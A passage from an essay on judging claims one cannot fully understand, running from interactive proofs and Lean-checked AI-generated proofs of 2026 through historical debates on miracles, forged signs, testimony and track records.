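In the first round, the prover keeps X as a variable, adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + (4X + 2) = 5X + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 and 7, which add up to 9 as claimed. To check whether 5X + 2 is the right formula, he then picks a random value, say X = 10, where it gives 52. The prover must now justify 52 as the sum of g(10, 0) and g(10, 1), and sends 10 + 32Y. The verifier picks Y = 5 and compares the result with his own calculation of g(10, 5). The table also shows what happens when a prover falsely claims a total of 10.

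| Step | Honest prover, claiming 9 | Dishonest prover, claiming 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends | 5X + 2 | 6X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed | 2 + 8 = 10, as claimed |
| Value at the random choice X = 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Prover sends | 10 + 32Y | 10 + 42Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 42 = 52, as required | 10 + 52 = 62, as required |
| Value at the random choice Y = 5 | 170, which leaves 69 | 220, which leaves 18 |
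| Verifier's own value of g(10, 5) | 69 | 69 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The dishonest prover passes every check except the last. Lies are usually caught this way because the verifier accepts only formulas that describe straight lines and, since 101 is prime, two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. The liar cannot send 5X + 2, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, not the false total he claimed, so he has to send a different line. The verifier has at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking the value where the two lines agree, which would let the liar finish with true statements and escape. Otherwise the liar has to defend another false total in the second round, where he again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping. His overall chance is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

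An honest prover always passes and a liar passes with probability at most 2/101, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at least 50.5. If the verifier initially gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, one acceptance raises that to at least 34%, two to 96% and three to 99.9%. Each run uses fresh random choices, so the 2/101 bound holds whatever happened in earlier runs, whereas Locke's further miracles might all depend on the same trick. If the verifier used a prime near 10^18 instead, a liar's chance of passing a single run would be about 2 in 10^18.

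The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices. If he knows in advance that the verifier will pick X = 10, he can falsely claim a total of 10 and send 90X + 61. At 0 and 1 this leaves 61 and 50, whose sum of 111 leaves 10, as claimed. At X = 10 it leaves 52, the correct value, so the prover can be truthful from then on and the verifier will accept the false total. A verifier who uses the date or a favourite number therefore has no protection, and neither does one facing a prover who can foresee the future.

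### What a proof checker checks

A judge can check a proof written out in full without asking questions the prover can't predict, so a dishonest prover would gain nothing by knowing the checks in advance. But ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in, and a reader without that expertise cannot tell a harmless gap from a fatal one.

Lean is a formal proof checker and programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a relatively small program, verifies that every step of a proposed proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. It applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. People who rely on the result must also check that the author has not added axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which marks a missing piece of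 proof.

A judge who accepts a claim on this basis does not need the claimant to be honest, or even to understand the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and he said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

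The organisations guarded against errors in the checker as well as in the proof. They ran several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages, so that a fault in one would be unlikely to appear in all. Two came with formal proofs that they could not accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also checked an inert copy of the files, because the originals might have contained malicious code. This last precaution is especially important when the judge has no reason to trust the claimant, since an impostor who cannot prove a theorem might try to tamper with the checker.

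The organisations certified "both the statement and the proof", but the kernel checks only the proof. A person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the claimant said in words. Lean's conventions make this harder than it sounds. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and so is any number divided by 0. Mathematicians who use Lean know these conventions and find them convenient, but somebody who overlooks them can write a formal statement that differs from the intended one and then prove it correctly.

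Five physicists did this kind of check on another proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on a sound mathematical footing, and it asked the physicists to assess the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied in November. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

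The physicists still had to know what the problem was, and that the result settled only half of it. The official prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and the new work does not help to prove this. Somebody who knew only that Lean had accepted a million lines of code could easily have believed that OpenAI had solved the whole problem.

### When the checked proof is not the written one

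Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an elementary example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a bad proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of their argument, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was still wrong.

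This happens because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean usually keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the system has to find another argument.

Bastounis and his co-authors found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean code contains a different bound and a substantially different argument for it. Bastounis and his co-authors claim only that the Lean code cannot establish that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

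How serious this is depends on what the judge wants to know. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, a judge who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. A mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives cannot rely on it, because Lean has checked only the estimate with five.

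### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

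About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, had Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 216 or so results had only written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some of those might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most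 of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he was mainly concerned about the results that lack Lean proofs.

Three withdrawals out of 722 give only a lower limit on the number of faulty papers, so the error rate could be higher than 0.4%. Experts could have read only a small part of the release in a day, and any mistakes nobody looked for went uncounted.

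Experts have since examined at least one of the most important results, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis with many of the same consequences. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 19 October 2026) reported that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, had been unpacked by number theorists. Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof draws on, were among those working to understand it. Dunn described it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Readers can now rely on people who have followed the proof's reasoning, as well as on whoever made the claim.

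The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently almost no one had understood any of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found much of the paper presenting the proof unclear and thought that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work was useful.

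Her difficulty is a good reason to want a better paper but only a weak reason to doubt the theorem. If the formal statement is the right one and the checker works, the theorem is true however badly the paper explains it. Without a Lean proof, her confusion would matter much more, because the paper's explanation would be the only evidence readers had.

The same difference affects how much the failures matter. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had not solved, which by the company's account number in the thousands. These failures don't affect a result that has a sound formal proof, just as 83 × 97 is 8051 however many wrong factors somebody tried first. But to judge an unchecked result, a reader needs to know how often the model produces a convincing argument that is wrong, and a list of only its apparent successes cannot show this.

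Formal checking also leaves some work that only people can do. At a meeting in London in October, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reported. A company could considerably reduce the remaining work by publishing the main formal statement and its definitions separately from the proof. An outside expert could then compare a manageable text with the original problem, even if the proof ran to millions of lines.

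### Claims without an exact statement

Both methods let a judge verify a claim without understanding the reasons for it, but the judge must know exactly what the claim is. The sum-check verifier never adds up the values, but he has the formula for g and can calculate g(10, 5). The physicists did not fully understand the Yang–Mills proof, but they understood the problem. Neither method works for Mansel's example of the unity of Christ with the Father, because a judge who cannot conceive what the unity is cannot say whether a formula expresses it.

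People can still formalise arguments about God. In 2014 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem-proving software to check versions of an argument for God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel. The software confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms in a version revised by Dana Scott. It also found that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript contradict one another, which nobody had noticed in decades of discussion. But a judge can't learn from these checks whether Scott's axioms are true. One of them is that necessary existence is a positive property, and a sceptic can reject it without disputing any step of the proof.

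Empirical claims have a similar gap. A program could confirm that the statistics in a trial of a stroke drug follow from the recorded data, but not that the patients existed, that they took the tablets, or that the doctors recorded every stroke. A historian's claim that Moses wrote a certain book depends on documents and judgements of probability for which nobody has complete rules. With moral claims, people disagree about the premises as well as the conclusions. Formalising part of an argument may show a judge which premises matter most, but somebody still has to assess them. Researchers have proposed debate between AI systems for such claims, partly because it does not require a formal statement.

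Even the translation from ordinary language into formal language has no general solution. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for all programs. Their result applies only to a method that must work in every case, so an expert may still be able to confirm that one short formal statement is the right translation.

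### Could a judge recognise an oracle?

Turing's theorem suggests a kind of sign that Locke and Mansel could not have considered. If a prophet could answer every question about whether a program will stop, he could do something that no computer can, however fast. Mansel's opponents might hope that a judge could recognise this ability from the answers alone.

Taner Edis and Maarten Boudry examined a more general version of this idea in *Beyond Physics?* (2014). They considered the view that combinations of rules and randomness best explain all the data we have. An oracle that produced certain kinds of non-computable answers would refute this view, but they found no easy answer to how anyone would evaluate a candidate. They also thought nobody had a plausible candidate, and concluded that the view is very likely correct.

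The halting problem shows the limits of this kind of checking. If the prophet says that a program will stop, the judge can run it and may see it stop. If he says that it will run forever, running it for a year proves little, because it might stop the next day. A formal proof can settle some of these cases, but no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list will settle all of them. Interactive proofs cannot settle the rest either, because Shamir's theorem covers only questions that a computer could settle in principle.

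A verifier can check more claims by questioning two provers instead of one. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues announced a proof that a fast verifier can confirm that a program stops, even if running it would take unimaginably long. The verifier does this by questioning two powerful provers who share entangled quantum particles and cannot communicate. The method does not cover claims that a program never stops. The verifier would also need to be sure that the provers could not communicate, which is hard to guarantee if their powers are unknown.

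Suppose the judge somehow confirms 1,000 of the prophet's answers, each of which a coin flip would have had a 50% chance of getting right. The judge can then rule out luck. But an ordinary program could store those 1,000 answers, or any finite number of them, and print them on request. The judge can rule out a particular known program that gets some of the answers wrong, but not every program that anybody could write, which leaves him in much the same position as Locke's brick-maker.

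## Can signs be faked, and can a judge interpret them?

Oracles that can solve the halting problem are hypothetical, but people have long had to judge prophets and healers by simpler signs. A judge who accepts signs as evidence must still ask whether an impostor produced this one, whether anyone present knows enough about nature to interpret it, and whether it happened at all.

### The suspicion of trickery

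Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, thought signs could never fully establish a prophet's claim. In the *Mishneh Torah*, his code of Jewish law, he wrote that people who believe because of signs still have doubts, since the prophet might have used magic. He thought Moses knew this and tried to decline his mission because of it. On this view, Moses performed his wonders in the desert to meet practical needs, such as feeding the hungry with manna, rather than to prove he was a prophet. The Israelites came to trust him completely, he wrote, only at Mount Sinai, where they heard God speak to him. Maimonides compared Moses and the people to two witnesses of the same event, neither of whom has to prove it to the other.

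Maimonides concludes that no later prophet can overturn the teaching of Moses by performing greater signs, because belief in Moses never rested on signs. This rules out the kind of contest that Locke thought should settle such disputes. But Maimonides' solution works only for people who were at Sinai. Everyone born later has only a report of what the crowd heard, and even the crowd could not have been sure that the voice wasn't a powerful spirit imitating God.

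Maimonides accepts that the signs of later prophets remain open to doubt. The law of Moses requires people to listen to a prophet who gives a sign, just as it requires a court to decide on the word of two witnesses who may be lying. The rule is sensible for a community that has to reach decisions, but it gives the judge no further evidence that the sign is genuine.

Locke also admitted that nobody knows the limits of what created spirits can do. But impostors can fake signs without the help of spirits. Blount, in *Miracles, No Violations of the Laws of Nature* (1683), describes confederates who learned an unwary man's secrets and repeated them to him as if they had come by revelation. The man might well think that nobody could have learned these secrets by ordinary means, because he had not seen anyone asking about him.

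### Signs that are hard to forge

A sign resists forgery if impostors produce it much less often than genuine claimants do. One way to achieve this is to make the sign more expensive for impostors. Suppose being believed is worth $100 to any claimant, and a sign costs a genuine claimant $30 and an impostor $150. Then only the genuine claimant has a reason to produce it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used a similar condition to explain why employers value degrees, which he assumed were easier for able people to earn.

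A high cost alone does not make a sign reliable. If the sign cost both claimants 80, both would pay, and the judge would learn nothing. A sign that works for small claims may also fail for large ones, because an impostor would pay 150 if being believed were worth 200. Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), thought the temptation to appear as an ambassador from heaven was strong enough that people would face many dangers for it.

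According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Paley defended the Christian miracles by arguing that the original witnesses deserved belief because they spent their lives in "labors, dangers, and sufferings" for what they said. This suffering is good evidence against deliberate fraud, because a liar expects no reward in heaven. It is much weaker evidence against error, since a sincere person who is mistaken will suffer just as willingly. Hume also describes a case between the two, in which someone first convinces himself and then uses "pious frauds" to help a cause he thinks holy. Such a person might die for the religion even though he faked the sign.

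The judge can also make forgery difficult by choosing the sign after the claimant has made the claim. In the second century a prophet named Alexander became famous in Paphlagonia, in what is now northern Turkey, partly by answering questions submitted in sealed scrolls. The satirist Lucian says he sent two scrolls that both asked where Homer came from, but had his servant say that one asked for a cure for a pain in the side and the other asked how best to travel to Italy. Alexander's replies recommended an ointment and advised going by land.

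An impostor who chooses the sign needs only one good trick. If the judge instead picks at random from 100 possible signs, an impostor who has prepared five has a 5% chance of success. The random questions in an interactive proof protect the verifier in the same way.

The judge must also choose good tests. In the Book of Judges, Gideon asks God to let dew fall on a fleece overnight while the ground stays dry. This is a poor test because wool might stay wet after the ground around it has dried. The next night he asks for a dry fleece on wet ground, which is harder to explain by differences in drying.

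Genuine prophets may refuse to perform on demand, and many religious people think it wrong to put God to the test. A judge can still learn a great deal from a success without holding a refusal much against a claimant. Suppose only 10% of genuine claimants would agree to a test and pass it, while 0.1% of impostors would pass. Success then multiplies the odds that a claimant is genuine by 100, while failure or refusal reduces them by only about 10%.

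A judge can test whether a sign is easy to fake by seeing how often people with no special power can produce it under the same conditions. In 1979 the magician James Randi arranged for two young conjurors to present themselves as psychics to a laboratory at Washington University in St Louis. They used ordinary tricks, and for a time the researchers thought they might have real powers. The researchers' scientific training had not prepared them for deliberate deception. Conjurors would have been better judges of the sign, though no better at judging a theory of psychic powers.

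### Knowing what nature can do

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued that a sign would not help the judge even if the judge were sure that there was no trick. He makes this argument in a chapter of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that a modern editor has reprinted as *Spinoza on Miracles*.

1. The power of nature is the power of God, so it has no limits, and we do not know all of nature's laws.
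2. When people call an event a miracle, they therefore mean only that they cannot explain it by comparing it with something familiar.
3. We learn about a thing only through what we clearly understand.
4. So an event beyond our understanding can teach us nothing about God.

If he is right, a judge who cannot understand a doctrine gains nothing by turning to an event that is also incomprehensible. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued similarly in *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764) that a miracle is an exception to the laws of nature, so anyone who wants to be sure that an event is a miracle must know all those laws.

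Blount, who borrowed heavily from Spinoza, gives examples of how unreliable people's sense of the miraculous is. Everyone would call it a miracle if a man turned into stone, but nobody says so when wood does, because it happens often. People in Blount's time understood it no better. Ordinary people also once took eclipses for supernatural events, even as astronomers were predicting them.

Spinoza's third step is too strong. A patient can learn from a series of cures that a medicine is effective without knowing how it works, but needs to know how often people recover without it. Similarly, a judge can use an event as evidence without understanding it, but needs some idea of how often it would happen if the claim were false. Someone who thinks it would almost never happen in that case is making a claim about nature, and may be wrong.

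The judge needs to know every law of nature, as Rousseau required, only to be certain. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a miracle might be an unrepeatable exception to a law of nature. If the law is simple and explains a great deal, it may be more reasonable to keep it and accept one exception than to replace it with a far more complicated law that covers the event. A physicist could reason like this about a stone that hovered for a minute and never did so again. Locke's brick-maker would have to take the physicist's word for it, and so would again be judging experts. The physicist would also have shown only that the known laws do not account for the event, not that God caused it.

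Time can settle some of these cases, but the judge usually has to decide sooner. If people later learn to produce or predict the event by ordinary means, as they did with eclipses, it was never good evidence of a divine mission. If generations of well-informed people try and fail, the case for an exception becomes stronger.

Rousseau thought the most reliable mark of a divine mission was the usefulness, beauty and truth of the doctrine, but that this mark was also the hardest to establish, because it takes study and reasoning. He listed the messengers' character next. He also thought his Protestant critics in Geneva could not insist on miracles, because Catholics could have demanded miracles from the first reformers as credentials, and the reformers would have had none to offer. In his imagined dialogue, the reformers answer that prodigies can deceive and that many false doctrines have relied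 on them.

### Is it enough to compare powers?

Locke tried to avoid the problem by having the judge compare claimants with each other, which does not require knowing what nature can do. The comparison works best when one claimant does everything the other does and more, or when one sign directly overcomes another, as when Moses's serpent ate the sorcerers' serpents.

Other comparisons are much harder. A judge has no obvious way to decide whether calming a storm takes more power than curing a palsy. Rockwood (2022), in *Locke and Hume on competing miracles*, says that Locke relies mostly on an intuitive grasp of which act takes more power, helped by the number of signs and by whether a rival can match them.

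A judge who relies on intuition may simply favour the side that knows more. When Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica in 1504, the islanders stopped supplying his crew with food. He knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, and told them that his God would show anger through the moon. The eclipse frightened them into bringing food again. If a local priest had opposed Columbus that night by performing ordinary cures, Locke's rule would have favoured Columbus.

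Even an accurate comparison proves less than Locke wanted. Spinoza points out that a miracle is a limited event, so the most anyone can infer from it is a cause with somewhat more power than the effect, not infinite power. He also notes that several causes may combine to do what none of them could do alone. For example, finding a piano on the fifth floor doesn't show that someone extraordinarily strong carried it there, because several people could have carried it together.

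Spinoza thought the Egyptians and Israelites could learn from the plagues only that some power greater than any they knew was looking after the Jews. He notes that the Israelites had seen all those signs and still made a golden calf to represent God.

The winner of Locke's contest is therefore stronger than the loser, but a judge can conclude that the winner is genuine only by assuming, as Locke did, that God would never let an impostor win.

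### Hume on testimony

Most believers have not seen any of the signs their religion is based on and rely on reports of them. Hume proposed that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Under his rule, the judge should compare how likely it is that the miracle happened with how likely it is that the testimony is false, and reject the less likely possibility.

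Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of having happened. A witness would certainly report it if it had, and would falsely report it one time in a thousand if it hadn't. After hearing the report, the judge should still think there is only about a 0.1% chance that the event happened, because a false report, though unlikely, is far more likely than the event.

A second witness who is just as reliable and has no connection with the first raises the probability to about 50%, and a third such witness raises it to 99.9%. But if there is even a one in 10,000 chance that something deceived all the witnesses together, such as a clever conjuror or a shared enthusiasm, the probability never rises above about 1%, however many witnesses there are.

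Hume's examples show why this matters. The Roman historian Tacitus reported that the emperor Vespasian had cured a blind man and a lame man in Alexandria. Eyewitnesses still confirmed the story after Vespasian's family had lost power and could no longer reward them for lying. In Hume's time, people attributed many cures to the Paris tomb of François de Pâris, a cleric from the strict Catholic movement of Jansenism. Witnesses swore to some of them before respected judges, and the Jesuits, the movement's enemies, never managed to refute them clearly. When opponents tried to discredit one cure, 120 people swore to it.

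Hume admits that this testimony is impressive but rejects it because of the "absolute impossibility or miraculous nature" of the events. If he means that they were literally impossible, no evidence could count in their favour and his rule would be useless. His stronger argument is that people who share a religious enthusiasm can supply any amount of testimony for an absurdity. In that case, 120 witnesses may provide little more evidence than one.

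He would accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600 if writers in every language agreed on it and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, and he thinks philosophers should then look for the cause. People in distant countries could hardly have shared one deception, and the darkness somewhat resembles other things we know about nature. But if every English historian agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three years, he would conclude that somebody had faked her death. If the story also served a new religion, he would reject it without examining it further.

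This last step does not always follow, because a report may have better support than most reports of its kind. A judge who follows Hume will also sometimes reject true reports. Hume thinks an Indian prince who had never seen ice reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, although they were true.

In 1697 Charles Leslie, an Anglican writer, listed four features that he thought would together make a historical report certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the event must have been observable by the senses, it must have happened in public, monuments and ceremonies must commemorate it, and these must date from the time of the event. The first two make it hard to deceive people at the time, and the other two make it hard to invent the story later. But Leslie's test doesn't account for how improbable the event was to begin with, so it cannot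 replace Hume's comparison.

A judge should also separate what witnesses saw from how they explained it. Blount's example is the biblical story that the sun stood still while Joshua fought the Amorites. The Hebrews believed the sun moved around a motionless earth, so they reported that the sun had stopped rather than that the day had been unusually long. They may have been honest and observant and still have misled later readers about what happened.

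### Do rival miracles cancel out?

Hume adds that religions contradict one another, so a miracle that supports one is evidence against the rest and against their miracles. He compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time. He thinks the judge can then rely on neither pair of witnesses.

Rockwood reviews several replies to this argument. David Johnson argues that evidence for a hypothesis need not count against its rivals. If we learn that the winning number in a lottery of 1,000 tickets is between 201 and 210, tickets 207 and 209 both become more likely to win. Jordan Howard Sobel also showed that two pieces of evidence that separately point in opposite directions may not cancel when the judge combines them. Rockwood answers that Hume has in mind something more like two equally reliable witnesses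 who disagree about whether a coin landed on heads, and that their evidence does cancel.

Locke had rejected the comparison on two grounds. He thought few miracles were in competition, because a miracle counts against another religion only if somebody performs it to establish a rival mission. The ancient pagans worshipped many gods, none of whom claimed to be the only one. Rockwood cites Travis Dumsday's example of a Hindu mother who prays to Ganesha for a dying child. If the child recovers, a Christian can believe that the Christian God answered her.

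Locke's other ground is that God would make sure a true revelation had the greatest evidence. Normally, evidence for a rival theory should make us less confident in our own, even if ours has more support. But if we knew that God would do this, finding more evidence for Christianity than for Islam would show that the evidence for Islam was misleading, because Islam would have had more if it were true. In Rockwood's terms, the greater evidence defeats the objection that rival evidence would otherwise raise. Rockwood presents this as a general strategy that would also work for Islam if Islam had the better evidence.

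The reasoning is valid if God has given that guarantee, but it leaves out the possibility that both religions are false. Suppose the judge thinks that religion A and religion B each have a 20% chance of being true, and that there is a 60% chance neither is. Suppose also that a true religion always has the better miracles, and that if neither is true, each is equally likely to have them.

| | Before comparing the miracles | After finding that A's are better |
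|---|---|---|
| A is true | 20% | 40% |
| B is true | 20% | 0% |
| Neither is true | 60% | 60% |

The comparison eliminates B and doubles the probability of A, but there is still a 60% chance that neither is true, so A is still probably false. Rockwood notes this possibility but sets it aside because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that the miracles of Jesus already make Christianity probable.

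B's miracles can still count against A at that earlier stage. A believer in A has to explain them as lies, mistakes or the work of lesser powers. The better these explanations are, the more reason there is to think that impressive evidence can arise without a true revelation, and that A's evidence did. Locke's answer would again depend on his assumption that God does not leave false signs unanswered.

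Hume's objection is therefore strongest when rival miracles have similar support and their defenders explain one another's miracles in the same ways. It is weak when only one side's reports are public, early and independent.

### Lessing's ditch

In his 1777 essay *On the Proof of the Spirit and of Power*, the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing was willing to accept that the reports of Jesus's miracles were as reliable as any historical reports could be, but he argued that this was not enough. Witnesses had seen the miracles themselves, while he had only reports, and reports of miracles are not miracles. Locke, by contrast, had said that someone who believes the history of a miracle puts himself in the place of a spectator.

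Lessing is right that a report of a sign is weaker evidence than seeing the sign. Suppose, as in the opening example about impostors, that 90% of genuine claimants and 1% of impostors can produce a sign. Suppose also that a report of a sign that occurred has a 90% chance of reaching later readers. The report's value depends on how often the same story would arise about a claimant who had produced no sign.

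| | Likelihood ratio for a spectator | For a reader, if 5% of claimants without a sign attract the story | For a reader, if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of impostors can produce the sign | 90 | about 14 | about 2.7 |
| No impostor can produce the sign | unlimited | about 16 | 2.8 |

A sign that no impostor could produce would be conclusive for someone who saw it, but it hardly helps someone who only reads about it more than a lesser sign does, because a more impressive miracle cannot make up for an unreliable report. It may even make the report less credible, since people enjoy telling such stories, as Hume observed, and so are more likely to invent them.

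Lessing's other objection was that "chance truths of history cannot become proof for necessary truths of reason", in the translation given by *The Problem of Revelation in Lessing*. According to *History and Truth*, none of his other assertions has been more influential in theology. Even if he could not dispute that Jesus had raised a dead man, Lessing did not see why he should therefore change his ideas about the nature of God. He anticipated the reply that the inspired biblical writers could not err, and answered that their inspiration was itself only historically certain. He called the gap between historical and necessary truths a "horrid broad ditch" that he could not cross, however often he tried.

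If proof means certainty, Lessing is right, because nobody can be more certain of a doctrine than of the historical facts on which it rests. But historical facts often give people good reason to believe necessary truths. A mathematical theorem could not have been false, yet most people who believe a difficult one do so because of a historical fact, namely that a mathematician said it was true.

The mathematician's word is good evidence because her earlier work shows that she can establish claims of the same kind. Raising a dead man does not by itself show that someone knows the truth about God's nature. The judge needs a reason to think that someone who can raise the dead also has this knowledge, such as a good argument that only God could have raised the man and that God would not have done it for a mistaken teacher. With such an argument, the judge can infer that the teaching is true, but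 this conclusion can be no more secure than the argument and the report of the miracle.

### Degrees and test scores

Forgery is as much a problem for ordinary credentials as for miracles. People buy false degrees, and a student who has seen the exam questions can outscore one who knows the subject. An AI system that has trained on a published test has the same advantage. The remedy is the same as for miracles. An examiner can set new questions after the candidates have finished preparing, as Lucian did with Alexander.

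One forged credential may also support others. In *The Laws Of The Basic Principles Of The Torah (Chapter 10)*, Maimonides says people should accept a prophet whom another prophet has vouched for, as Israel believed in Joshua on Moses's word before Joshua had performed any sign. Universities work similarly when their graduates examine the next generation. If the first examiner was a fraud, everyone who relies on the later ones is at risk.

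The problem of recognition is less serious for tests, because examiners can find out how people without the knowledge would score. Someone who guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options will get about 25% right, and an examiner can also give the test to people who have never studied the subject, but no one can measure the powers of angels in these ways. A layperson who sees only that one candidate scored 62% and another 55% is comparing powers, as Locke recommended, but still doesn't know whether either candidate is competent.

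Reports of test results are usually easy to check while the institution that gave the test still exists. Hume's argument about rival religions mostly does not apply, since a degree from one university is no evidence against a degree from another. Lessing's second objection does apply, because examiners can mark only questions whose answers they can establish, but a judge may want to rely on the successful candidate for questions nobody else can answer.

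## What a track record proves about claims nobody can check

Examiners who mark a candidate's answers are compiling a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. If someone has been right about everything we could check, we seem to have some reason to believe them about things we cannot check. How much reason depends on how the record came about and on what the new claims have in common with the old ones.

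### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a judge checks 300 of a claimant's answers and finds no mistakes. If the claimant were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it would be lower at higher error rates. The judge can therefore put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. With no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

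The 95% is how often the method works, not how likely this particular claimant is to be reliable. Suppose 99% of claimants are wrong 2% of the time and the other 1% are never wrong. Among those who get 300 out of 300 right, about 19% will still come from the group that is wrong 2% of the time.

The limit applies to unchecked answers only if they resemble the checked ones. A judge can make sure of this by choosing at random which answers to check. If the claimant has answered 100,000 questions, the judge can draw 300, check those, and apply the limit to the other 99,700, because any of them could have been drawn. The limit does not cover claims that nobody can check, because the judge could never have drawn one.

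### A perfect record from guesswork

A swindler can guarantee that someone sees him make ten correct yes-or-no predictions in a row, though a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten such predictions, and he mails each one to a different person. Whatever happens, one of them sees a perfect record and knows nothing about the other 1,023 letters.

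How much she should trust him depends on how common such swindlers are. Suppose that for every genuine forecaster, who writes to one person and is always right, there is one swindler who writes to 1,024 people. Each produces exactly one reader with a perfect record, so there is a 50% chance that her forecaster is genuine. With ten swindlers for every genuine forecaster, that chance falls to 1 in 11.

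The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 people guess independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. An investor who picks the fund with the best results of the past decade may be picking the luckiest manager. A company that trains many AI models and publishes only the best scores may mislead its readers in the same way.

The judge can avoid this by choosing the forecaster first and counting only later predictions. The swindler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting his next ten predictions right for the same reader. A complete list of the claimant's predictions, like the one Sutherland wanted from OpenAI, would also help.

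### Scoring probabilities

Many experts give probabilities instead of definite answers, and these are harder to score. A dry day does not prove a forecaster wrong if they gave a 70% chance of rain. The usual check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they say 70%, about 20% of the days when they say 20%, and so on.

Calibration does not require much knowledge. If wet and dry days always alternate, a forecaster who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who has noticed the pattern and says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one.

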